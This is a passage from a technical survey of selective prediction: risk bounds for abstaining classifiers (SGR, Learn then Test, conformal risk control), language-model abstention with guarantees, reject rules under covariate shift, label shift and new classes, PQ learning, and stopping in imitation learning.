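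With no errors, the equation is (1 − b)^n = δ. For 1,000 accepted scans and δ = 0.001, b is 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), so the hospital can be 99.9% confident that the selective risk is at most about 0.69%. Three errors would raise the bound to about 1.3%. Certifying a selective risk of 0.5% at this confidence takes at least 1,379 accepted scans without an error, however good the score is.

### The SGR algorithm

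Geifman and El-Yaniv built an algorithm on this bound and called it selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, m calibration examples, a target risk r* and δ. With 5,000 calibration scans, it works as follows:

1. Sort the scans from least to most confident.
2. Start with the whole list as the search range. Set the number of steps to log₂ m, rounded up, which is 13.
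3. Use the confidence of the scan in the middle of the range as the threshold. The classifier accepts that scan and all the more confident ones, so the first step accepts half the scans.
4. Count the errors among the accepted scans and compute the exact bound, with δ/13 in place of δ.
5. If the bound is below r*, continue in the less confident half of the range to gain coverage. Otherwise, continue in the more confident half.
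6. After 13 steps, output the last threshold and its bound.

The last threshold may not have passed the test in step 5, so the final bound can be above r*. A user should check the bound or keep the last threshold that passed.

Dividing δ by 13 corrects for the 13 chances of a misleadingly good sample. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/13, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most δ. The correction loosens the bound only slightly because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ. The table shows the bound at δ = 0.001 for 1,000 accepted scans without an error.

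| Thresholds corrected for | Level used for each | Bound on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.001 | 0.69% |
| 13 search steps | 0.001/13 | 0.94% |
| all 5,000 possible thresholds | 0.001/5,000 | 1.53% |

### A search path that depends on the labels

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, but only the first is independent of the labels. The second is one of two possibilities, depending on the errors in the first step, and the search could reach any of roughly 5,000 thresholds. A lucky sample can both lead the search to a bad threshold and make that threshold pass. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra. It states the binomial bound for a fixed threshold but then runs the same search.

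Dividing by 13 is still enough if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance, the true selective risk never falls as coverage rises, and the algorithm returns the last threshold that passed. Call a threshold unsafe if its true risk is above the target. If a safe threshold fails the test, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe, so no unsafe threshold can pass after that. The first unsafe threshold to pass must therefore lie on the path where every safe threshold passes and every earlier unsafe one fails. That path does not depend on the labels and has at most 13 thresholds.

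This argument does not work for arbitrary scores, which SGR is meant to allow. If the most confident predictions are often wrong, some of the stricter thresholds may be unsafe too. Correcting for all 5,000 thresholds would cover this case, but with the drawback shown in the last row of the table.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the problem and needs no correction. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) test, for each threshold, the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the target. The user chooses the order without looking at the calibration data, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The procedure can therefore accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order. The position of that threshold does not depend on the calibration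 labels, so the probability of accepting it is at most δ.

The guarantee holds even if the risk does not rise steadily with coverage, although the procedure may then stop early and lose coverage. The first threshold must accept enough examples to be able to pass. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target and δ = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. A threshold that accepts exactly 25 passes if there is at most one error among them.

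### The guarantees reported in 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with softmax response as the score and δ = 0.001. Their best-known results are a 1% error rate at about 79% coverage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 2% error rate at nearly 60% coverage on ImageNet. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable classes. In each experiment, they used half of the validation images to set the threshold and the other half to test it. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and approximate sample sizes.

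| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk | 1% | 2% |
| Accepted calibration images | about 3,911 | about 14,845 |
| Errors among them | about 31 | about 269 |
| Reported bound | 0.99% | 2.00% |
| Bound from the formula, with correction | about 1.5% | about 2.3% |
| Coverage on test images | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Selective risk on test images | 0.92% | 1.89% |

The reported bounds are lower than those the formula gives for these counts. If the true selective risk on CIFAR-10 were 0.99%, a sample of this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, rather than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence requires. The corresponding probability for ImageNet is about 5%. At 99.9% confidence, the data support upper bounds of about 1.5% for CIFAR-10 and 2.3% for ImageNet.

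In all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target, the selective risk on the test images was below the reported bound. But many of these combinations shared the same images, and each used a single split, so they cannot show whether a bound fails once in a thousand calibrations or once in twenty.

### Limiting released errors over all questions

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that instead limits the expected value of a loss, so its guarantee holds only on average. The loss must never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. For abstention, a suitable loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, because abstaining more often never raises it.

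Suppose that a language model has 999 calibration questions and the target is 5%. The method chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which

(wrong answers released + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05,

so it allows 49 wrong answers. The added 1 stands for the next question, whose label is unknown and which the method counts as an error in advance. If all 1,000 labels were known, one could choose the lowest threshold that released at most 50 wrong answers. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it would be one of the released errors is at most 5%. The actual threshold is at least as strict as that one.

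*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses this method to decide when a language model should say "I don't know", with a score based on how similar the model judges its own sampled answers to be. The loss given in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows that the guarantee limits the wrong answers the model gives as a share of all questions, including those it declines to answer. A model that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong therefore meets a 5% target, even though 25% of its answers are wrong. A person who reads only the answers would probably care more about the 25% error rate.

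*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is over both the calibration data and the new input. One hospital's threshold can therefore give an error rate above the target, as long as other hospitals' thresholds give rates below it. In a tumour-outlining experiment with a 10% target for missed pixels, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a mean of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The mean met the target, but given that spread, many individual splits must have exceeded it. A guarantee on the average reduces coverage less than a high-probability guarantee does. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) gives a construction that can improve any valid method of this kind while keeping the same guarantee.

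### Why selective risk is harder to control on average

The guarantee from conformal risk control does not directly apply to the error rate among released answers, because abstaining more can raise that rate, as in the earlier table of ten scans. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee still holds approximately if the threshold is stable, meaning that removing one calibration example hardly changes it. The expected loss can then exceed the target by up to β, a measure of the threshold's instability.

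On ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the estimated β was 0.006. The uncorrected method had a selective accuracy just below 90%, and subtracting β from the target raised it slightly above 90%. A *Learn then Test* threshold with δ = 0.1 was more conservative and varied more between samples. However, the estimate of β came from resampling the calibration data, which has no general finite-sample guarantee.

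Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, identified another gap. The loss in this analysis is averaged over all inputs, so an excess of β in the loss becomes β divided by coverage in the selective risk. At 20% coverage, an excess of 0.006 in the loss becomes 0.03 in the selective risk. Angelopoulos stated the accuracy guarantee without dividing by coverage.

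Wang and colleagues also found a counterexample to the guarantee of a simpler rule from earlier in 2026, called linear expectation constraints. The rule accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the number of errors plus one at or below the target error rate times the number accepted. For 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, they constructed a population on which the rule's selective risk is 20.8%.

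Their replacement works in two stages. The first uses separate data to find an "anchor", a threshold that is safe with high probability, and measures its margin. The margin is the anchor's coverage multiplied by the gap between its error rate and the target. The second stage uses new calibration data to lower the threshold, but only by a limited number of examples. In the less cautious of the two versions, this limit h satisfies roughly

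(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1) × margin,

where α is the target and n is the number of calibration examples. The limit assumes the worst case, that every added answer is wrong. The result is control of the error rate among released answers, on average over the second calibration set. The high-probability part covers only the anchor.

The next table shows the share of questions answered and the error rate among the answers for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a 20% target. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, and TriviaQA asks for free-text answers to factual questions.

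| Dataset | Earlier rule | Anchor alone | Anchor with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100.0% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% / 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model could have answered almost every question while keeping its error rate within the target, but the new method made it abstain on more than a fifth of them. On TriviaQA, the new method's coverage was about 25 percentage points lower than that of the earlier rule, whose error rate was right at the target. Versions of *Learn then Test* answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, and their guarantee applies with high probability to the threshold in use. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer the new method.

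### Binomial bounds for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) aims to limit the error rate among released answers with high probability, but its theorem does not cover the algorithm used in its experiments. The theorem fixes K thresholds in advance and tests each at level δ/K. The algorithm instead tries every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the most lenient one that passes. The paper justifies this by fixed-order testing, which is valid only if the procedure stops at the first failure, but the algorithm continues past failures. If it did stop at the first failure, it would stop at the first threshold, because a single accepted answer is too little evidence to pass the test.

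In tests on seven models, the average error rate was usually below the target. With a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 66% of the questions and was wrong on 4.4% of those. Replacing the exact bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser approximation, reduced the share answered to 45%.

Vicuna-13B, which was wrong on 35% of all the questions, was a harder case. The method found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits, and in the other 14 the average error rate was 5.5%. A valid guarantee allows this because it limits how often a bad threshold is returned across all calibrations, including those that return nothing. If a model rarely qualifies, the calibrations in which it does are disproportionately those where the data happened to make it look more accurate than it is.

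The overall error rate can also meet its limit while the rate for one group of questions is much higher. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each group and divide δ by the number of groups. They aim to keep the error rate among released answers below the target in every group at once, with high probability. On ARC-Challenge, they grouped questions as easy, medium or hard based on the model's own confidence. The table shows the trade-off with a 10% target and δ = 0.05.

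| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, group thresholds | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

For Qwen3-4B, dividing δ among the groups accounted for only about 11 of the 37 percentage points of lost coverage. Most of the rest came from how the method sets thresholds. It starts with the smallest groups and calibrates each larger group only on the questions the smaller ones left unanswered, which tend to be harder. The default version reuses the same data at every level, so its guarantee has an extra error term. A version with separate data for each level avoids this term, but its coverage is up to about 5 percentage points lower.

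With the single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the nominal 5%. One plausible cause is that the method picks the most lenient of 100 thresholds without correcting for the choice, a flaw the group version shares. Another is that the trials split one fixed pool of questions in half, so whenever the calibration half has unusually few errors, the test half has unusually many. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the excess to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which they say made the bound loose. This is less plausible because a loose bound should cause fewer violations.

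### What a valid guarantee leaves open

A selection rule can have a valid guarantee and still accept few or no predictions. The earlier classifier, for example, gives every scan the same confidence, although it is wrong on 5% of the sharp scans and 45% of the blurred ones, or 25% overall. With a 10% target, SGR would find no threshold that meets the target and accepts any scans, while a rule that accepted only the sharp scans would cover half of all scans with a 5% error rate. The guarantee is equally valid whether the score is total or epistemic uncertainty, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The better score is the one that gives more coverage at the same target.

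The limit also applies to an average over the accepted inputs. If 90% of the accepted scans were sharp and 10% blurred, the selective risk would be 9%, which meets the 10% target even though nearly half the answers on blurred scans would be wrong. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect on CommonsenseQA. For every 100 questions, extending the anchor added about 10.3 answers from Qwen2.5-32B, and 23% of them were wrong. The overall error rate stayed well below the 20% target because the anchor's answers were much more accurate. A user who considered a referral less bad than 0.23 errors would have been better off without the added answers.

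The guarantee limits the rate of answers that the calibration labels count as wrong. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA tests, an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. The guarantee therefore limits the rate of answers scoring below 0.6, which may differ from the rate of false answers.

All of these proofs assume that future inputs come from the same population as the calibration data. *Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021) used SGR with δ = 0.001 to decide when to trade futures on five metals, based on predicted price changes over 30-minute intervals. Markets change over time and successive intervals are related, so the proof does not support 99.9% confidence for these trades. Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues changed the proportions of easy and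 hard questions, the error rate under the single threshold exceeded its target in up to 47% of trials.

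## What theory says about abstention when the data change

A distribution shift can change the inputs, the class frequencies or the set of possible classes, and the best reject rule depends on which of these changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital may start scanning older patients, but the probability of disease given a particular scan does not change. In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same on a scan. When there are new classes, patients may have diseases that were not in the training data.

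### When only the inputs change

Chow's rule depends on an input only through its conditional risk, so covariate shift does not change the ideal reject region. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls this shift "rather benign in principle" because the classifier needs no change. A threshold derived from a stated cost remains optimal, but one chosen to meet a target does not, because meeting the target depends on how common each kind of input is.

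In an earlier example, 60% of scans had a conditional risk of 0.05, 20% had 0.20 and 20% had 0.40. Suppose the shares change to 20%, 30% and 50%, and the hospital keeps its old rule.

| Rule fixed before the shift | Coverage before | Coverage after | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost 0.25 | 80% | 50% | 0.088 | 0.140 |
| Target risk 0.10 | 83% | 58% | 0.100 | 0.177 |
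| Target coverage 90% | 90% | 75% | 0.122 | 0.227 |

With a fixed cost, the drop in coverage is the right response to harder scans. The other two rules miss their targets. To bring selective risk back to 0.10, the hospital would have to reject all the riskiest scans and two thirds of the middle group, leaving 30% coverage.

A guarantee computed on the old scans fails in the same way. For a fixed rule, the share of all inputs answered wrongly can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If a rule gave wrong answers on 5% of all inputs before a shift of distance 0.10, it can give them on at most 15% afterwards.

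The harder problem is estimating the conditional risk where training data were sparse. Franc and Paplham note that a learned predictor depends on how common an input is, although the ideal rule does not. In their example of fitting a straight line, total uncertainty rises with the squared distance from the training inputs, so the predictor abstains on distant inputs without a separate detector for them.

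This works only if the true relation is a straight line. Suppose it also contains a slight bend, 0.05x². For inputs between −2 and 2, the bend changes y by at most 0.2, which is hard to detect among a thousand examples when the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6. At x = −8, total uncertainty would be about 0.3, but the expected squared error would be roughly 9, because every candidate is a straight line and their predictions are all wrong by nearly the same amount. The predictor would still answer, since its total uncertainty is below the rejection cost of 2.

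### Why a network can grow more confident far from its data

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one its logits are linear functions of the input. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

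If there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 1 per unit of distance, confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10. With temperature scaling at T = 3, the model reaches the same confidences at three times the distance, and a confidence threshold still accepts the most distant inputs first. The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness.

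Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, which behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the training examples, the logits are therefore close to zero, and every class gets nearly the same probability.

Averaging over the weights of a ReLU network also limits its confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution. For two classes, the averaged logit is approximately

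z(x) = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)),

where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights. Far from the data, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to distance, so z levels off. The predicted label does not change.

But z may level off at a value that still gives very high confidence. The proven upper limit on z is ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where λ is the variance of the weights in their least uncertain direction. If ‖μ‖ and λ are both 1, confidence can reach at most 0.83. If λ is 0.01 instead, the limit on confidence is 0.9999999, which is too high to be useful for a reject rule. More training data usually reduces λ. A wider prior lowers the confidence far away, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative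 Neural Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm with a similar guarantee for networks with fixed weights.

A calibration test on ordinary data will not reveal the problem, because few of the test inputs lie far from the training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, explain why good calibration can conflict with caution. If the only observation so far is of class 1, an estimator that matches observed frequencies gives class 1 a probability of 1 for the next case, while one with a uniform prior gives it two thirds. The prior biases the estimate towards one half, which hardly matters where data are plentiful and prevents overconfidence where they are scarce. In their synthetic tests, none of the deep-learning methods consistently signalled a lack of data, although all were reasonably well calibrated on familiar inputs.

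### When the class frequencies change

Under label shift, even a perfect set of old posteriors is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), and only p(y) has changed. Let w(y) be the new frequency of class y divided by its old frequency. The corrected posterior is

p_new(y|x) = w(y) p_old(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) p_old(k|x).

Tasche gives the two-class version, and *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) gives the general form. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of malignant and benign scans, but only 10% of the hospital's scans are malignant. Then w is 0.2 for "malignant" and 1.8 for "benign". If the model gives a scan a 0.9 probability of malignancy, the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "malignant" and 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 for "benign", so the corrected probability of malignancy is 0.5.

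The next table shows the decisions when abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the rule answers when confidence is at least 0.8.

| Old probability of malignancy | Corrected probability | Decision without correction | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | abstain | "benign" |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | abstain | "benign" |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | abstain | abstain |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | "malignant" | abstain |
| 0.98 | 0.84 | "malignant" | "malignant" |

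The uncorrected rule rejects scans that are now easy and answers on scans that are now about equally likely to be malignant or benign. In terms of the old probability, the best reject region was 0.20 to 0.80 and is now 0.69 to 0.97. The correction does not change how the scans rank by malignancy probability, but it changes how they rank by confidence, because the least certain scans are now those with an old probability of 0.9. A user with a target coverage therefore needs the correction too.

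Risk guarantees also need to be recalculated when class frequencies change. Suppose a rule answers on 80% of scans in each class and mislabels 2% of all malignant scans and 10% of all benign ones. With equal class frequencies, its selective risk is 0.06/0.8 = 7.5%. With 10% malignant scans, it is 0.092/0.8 = 11.5%, which exceeds a 10% limit. The hospital can calculate this without new labels because label shift does not alter the rates within each class. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses the same kind of reweighting to restore calibration. How well this works depends on how unequal the weights are.

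The hospital needs the new class frequencies. If the classifier used to flag 90% of malignant scans and 20% of benign ones, and now flags 27% of all scans, the malignant share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q is 0.1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses this problem.

Tasche shows that many different corrections can produce the same overall frequency, so knowing the new frequency is not enough to choose one. If the malignant share fell to 10% because the hospital now scans many people who are obviously healthy, the change is covariate shift, and an old probability of 0.9 is still correct, whereas under label shift it should be lowered to 0.5. Unlabelled scans can help to distinguish the two, since label shift requires the new scans to follow a mixture of the old malignant and benign distributions in different proportions.

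### When new classes appear

A model trained only on malignant and benign tumours divides all its probability between those two labels, even when a scan shows an infection. Suppose that among scans that look alike, 90% show an infection, 9% a malignant tumour and 1% a benign one. Even a model that is exactly right about tumours gives these scans a 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 probability of malignancy. On another scan, infection is impossible and the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for malignant and 0.4 for benign. A confidence threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 accepts the first prediction and rejects the second, although the first is wrong 91% of the time and the second 40%.

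The optimal rule follows from Chow's argument with one more term. Let a share π of the hospital's inputs be out of distribution, meaning that they belong to none of the training classes. Their density is p_out(x), and that of the ordinary inputs is p_in(x). Answering on an ordinary input has the conditional risk r(x), answering on an out-of-distribution input has a loss of b, and abstaining always has a loss of c. Weighting each loss by how often the input arises, answering is better when

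(1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) b ≤ c [(1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)].

Dividing by (1 − π) p_in(x) and rearranging gives

r(x) + [π/(1 − π)] (b − c) g(x) ≤ c, where g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x).

So the rule adds a multiple of a density ratio to the conditional risk and rejects an input when the sum exceeds a threshold. With π = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.25, the ratio is multiplied by 0.083. The rule then rejects an input with a conditional risk of 0.05 if its density is more than 2.4 times as high under the out-of-distribution distribution as under the ordinary one.

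Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of this form for 0/1 loss. It reduces to Chow's rule when accepting an out-of-distribution input carries no loss. They also describe a case with a new class in which the optimal rule rejects when the softmax response is high, the opposite of usual practice. But their threshold in this case varies with the input and contains the same softmax response. The response therefore cancels, and the rule becomes a threshold on the probability of the new class.

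Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, extended the result to other losses and to the case where the user sets a minimum share of ordinary inputs to accept. In that case, the weight on the density ratio does not depend on π, which is usually unknown and may change from month to month. The threshold still depends on the input distributions.

They also proved that no algorithm can learn the optimal rule from ordinary data alone for every possible p_out, because the same training set is compatible with out-of-distribution inputs that lie anywhere, including among the ordinary ones. A detector that rejects inputs that were rare in training avoids this problem by treating p_out as roughly uniform, so it also rejects rare but ordinary patients. Franc and colleagues instead estimate g from the output of a second classifier, which they train to distinguish the training inputs from unlabelled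 inputs collected during the model's actual use.

All of this is consistent with Chow's rule. If answering on an out-of-distribution input counts as an error, then b is 1, and the rule is to answer when the total probability of error is at most c. Total uncertainty would be the right score if the model's predictive distribution included the probability that none of its labels applies, which a standard softmax leaves out.

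### The likelihood-ratio form

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right on an input and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of the inputs it gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of right predictions, accepting an input when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold lets through the fewest wrong ones.

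Bayes' theorem connects this ratio to the conditional risk. If e is the classifier's overall error rate and R(x) its probability of error at x in actual use, then

p_c(x)/p_w(x) = [(1 − R(x))/R(x)] × [e/(1 − e)].

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of error. Heng and Soh prove that softmax response is optimal if it equals the probability of being right at each input. This condition is stronger than ordinary calibration, and the example of the sharp and blurred scans did not meet it.

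In the formula, covariate shift changes e but not R(x), so the ideal ranking stays the same, and the user can restore a target coverage by using unlabelled inputs to adjust the threshold. A new class changes R(x) and therefore the ranking.

The new form mainly suggests other ways to estimate the ratio. Heng and Soh propose two scores based on a network's internal features. Δ-MDS fits Gaussian distributions to the features of correctly and incorrectly classified training examples, then compares a new input's distances to them. Δ-KNN compares the input's distances to the nearest correctly and incorrectly classified examples. The optimality proof for Δ-MDS assumes that the features are Gaussian, and the one for Δ-KNN assumes unlimited data.

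Both scores use training examples from before the shift. If an input is so far from these examples that its distances to the correctly and incorrectly classified ones are almost equal, Δ-KNN is close to zero. This middling score does not signal a problem, and whether the rule rejects the input depends on the threshold. Experiments are needed to measure how the scores perform under real shifts.

### What abstention can guarantee under any shift

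PQ learning gives a guarantee without knowing the type of shift in the inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it for problems with two classes. The learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from the distribution Q on which it will be used. It has to output a selective classifier that, with high probability, meets two conditions:

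- It answers wrongly on at most a small share of inputs from Q.
- It rejects at most a small share of inputs from P.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that without a limit on rejections, a learner could satisfy the error condition by always abstaining. The limit applies to rejections under P because no useful limit is possible under Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, the only safe choice may be to reject everything.

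The basic version assumes that one fixed rule determines every label under both P and Q, and that this rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Suppose tumours above some unknown size are malignant. In the training data, all tumours below 10 mm are benign, all above 14 mm are malignant, and none lie between. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples. Here it might put the cut-off at 12 mm.
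2. Search for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees on more than a share ε of the unlabelled test inputs still accepted. A cut-off at 14 mm qualifies if many new tumours measure 12 to 14 mm.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat the search until it finds no such rule.

The proof uses the fact that the true rule agrees with the classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were wrong on more than ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would be a rule of the kind sought in step 2, and the search would continue. Each round rejects more than ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

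If almost no new tumours fall in the gap, the algorithm answers there, since few errors can result. It needs the unlabelled test inputs to see how many do. An adversary who knows a selection rule fixed in advance can find one accepted input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved unlabelled examples to be necessary. A hospital that must answer each scan immediately can still run the check on each day's scans and flag suspicious groups afterwards.

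The share of Q that the classifier rejects is at most the share of P it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the distance is 0.4 and the classifier rejects 1% of P, it rejects at most 41% of Q. With the same 1% rejection rate on P, rejected inputs that are at most three times as common under Q as under P make up at most 3% of Q.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. For a single cut-off, with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples and 99% confidence, the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues limits errors to 19% of Q and rejections to 9.5% of P. With a million of each, the limits are about 2.2% and 1.1%. For some classes of rules, the combined rate of errors and rejections cannot fall faster than the square root of d/n, where d measures the complexity of the class and n is the number of examples. Ordinary learning without a shift achieves an error rate close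 to d/n. The error limit is a share of all inputs rather than of accepted inputs, so the selective risk can be much higher when coverage is low.

Noisy or changing labels weaken the guarantee further. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare the learner with the rule in the class that has the lowest combined error on P and Q. Suppose this rule errs on 1% of each, and no rule does better on P. If the learner may reject a share η of P, their improved bound on wrong answers is about 0.01 + 0.02/η, which is 21% for η = 0.1 and 5% for η = 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

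Computation is another obstacle. Without assumptions about P, PQ learning is as hard as problems in learning theory that have been open for decades, even for very simple rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues get efficient algorithms for several classes of rules by assuming a known, well-behaved P, such as a Gaussian. They look for statistics that are much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and reject the inputs that cause the difference.

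Rejectron uses no probabilities, but it is compatible with a threshold on total uncertainty. When a fixed rule determines the labels, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, so total and epistemic uncertainty are equal. Rejectron protects against every rule that fits the data, while the Bayesian predictor averages over those rules. Both would fail at the bend in the straight-line example, because the true relation was not among the candidates.

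### Stopping in the middle of a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where an agent learns to act by copying an expert. The agent has full demonstrations from a training environment, but from the new environment it has only the situations the expert encountered, not the expert's actions. For a self-driving car, these might be dashcam videos with steering commands from one city and dashcam videos alone from another.

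The agent follows one policy that fits all the demonstrations and checks it against a small set of other policies that also fit them. At each step it compares the policies' actions, and it stops the first time they differ. For example, a car trained on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard if policies that gave the same turns on dry roads gave different turns in the snow.

A few checking policies are enough because of a symmetry. If we draw K + 1 policies at random from the same distribution and call one of them the expert, the chance that the expert departs from the agent's policy before the K others do is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 checking policies, this limit is 1%. The proof then uses a result from game theory to choose the distribution so that a similar limit holds whichever policy is the expert's.

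The method guarantees that the agent rarely stops in the training environment and that its expected cost before stopping in the new one is close to the expert's. Checking every step separately would multiply the required data by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. Checking whole sequences avoids this factor if the total cost of a task has a fixed limit. The basic version assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. For experts who vary their actions, Goel and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, instead of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted excess cost.

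The guarantee compares the agent only with the expert, so the agent inherits the expert's mistakes. It may also stop immediately in a very unfamiliar environment. The analysis excludes any losses after the agent stops, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over safely but not for a patient who still needs sepsis treatment.

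## Benchmark tests of softmax response and trained selectors

Under 0/1 loss, softmax response is one minus the total uncertainty of a single network. A benchmark that counts errors among accepted inputs therefore tests how well total uncertainty works when the probabilities are only a network's estimates. The experiments in this section use test data that resemble the training data.

In an early comparison from 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested softmax response against Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an input through the network many times, each time with a random set of units switched off. It uses the variance of the output for the most probable class as the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores had nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with softmax response and over 20% with dropout. A plausible reason is that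 variance doesn't measure how high the output is. If the top class gets 0.4 in every run, the variance is zero and the rule accepts the prediction, although it is probably wrong. Such outputs should be more common with ImageNet's thousand classes than with ten.

### How trained selectors work

SelectiveNet adds three outputs, or heads, to a shared network. One head classifies, a second outputs a selection score k(x) between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head also classifies but plays no part in the final decision. For a target coverage c, the main part of the training loss is

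mean of k(x)·loss(x) / mean of k(x) + λ max(0, c − mean of k(x))².

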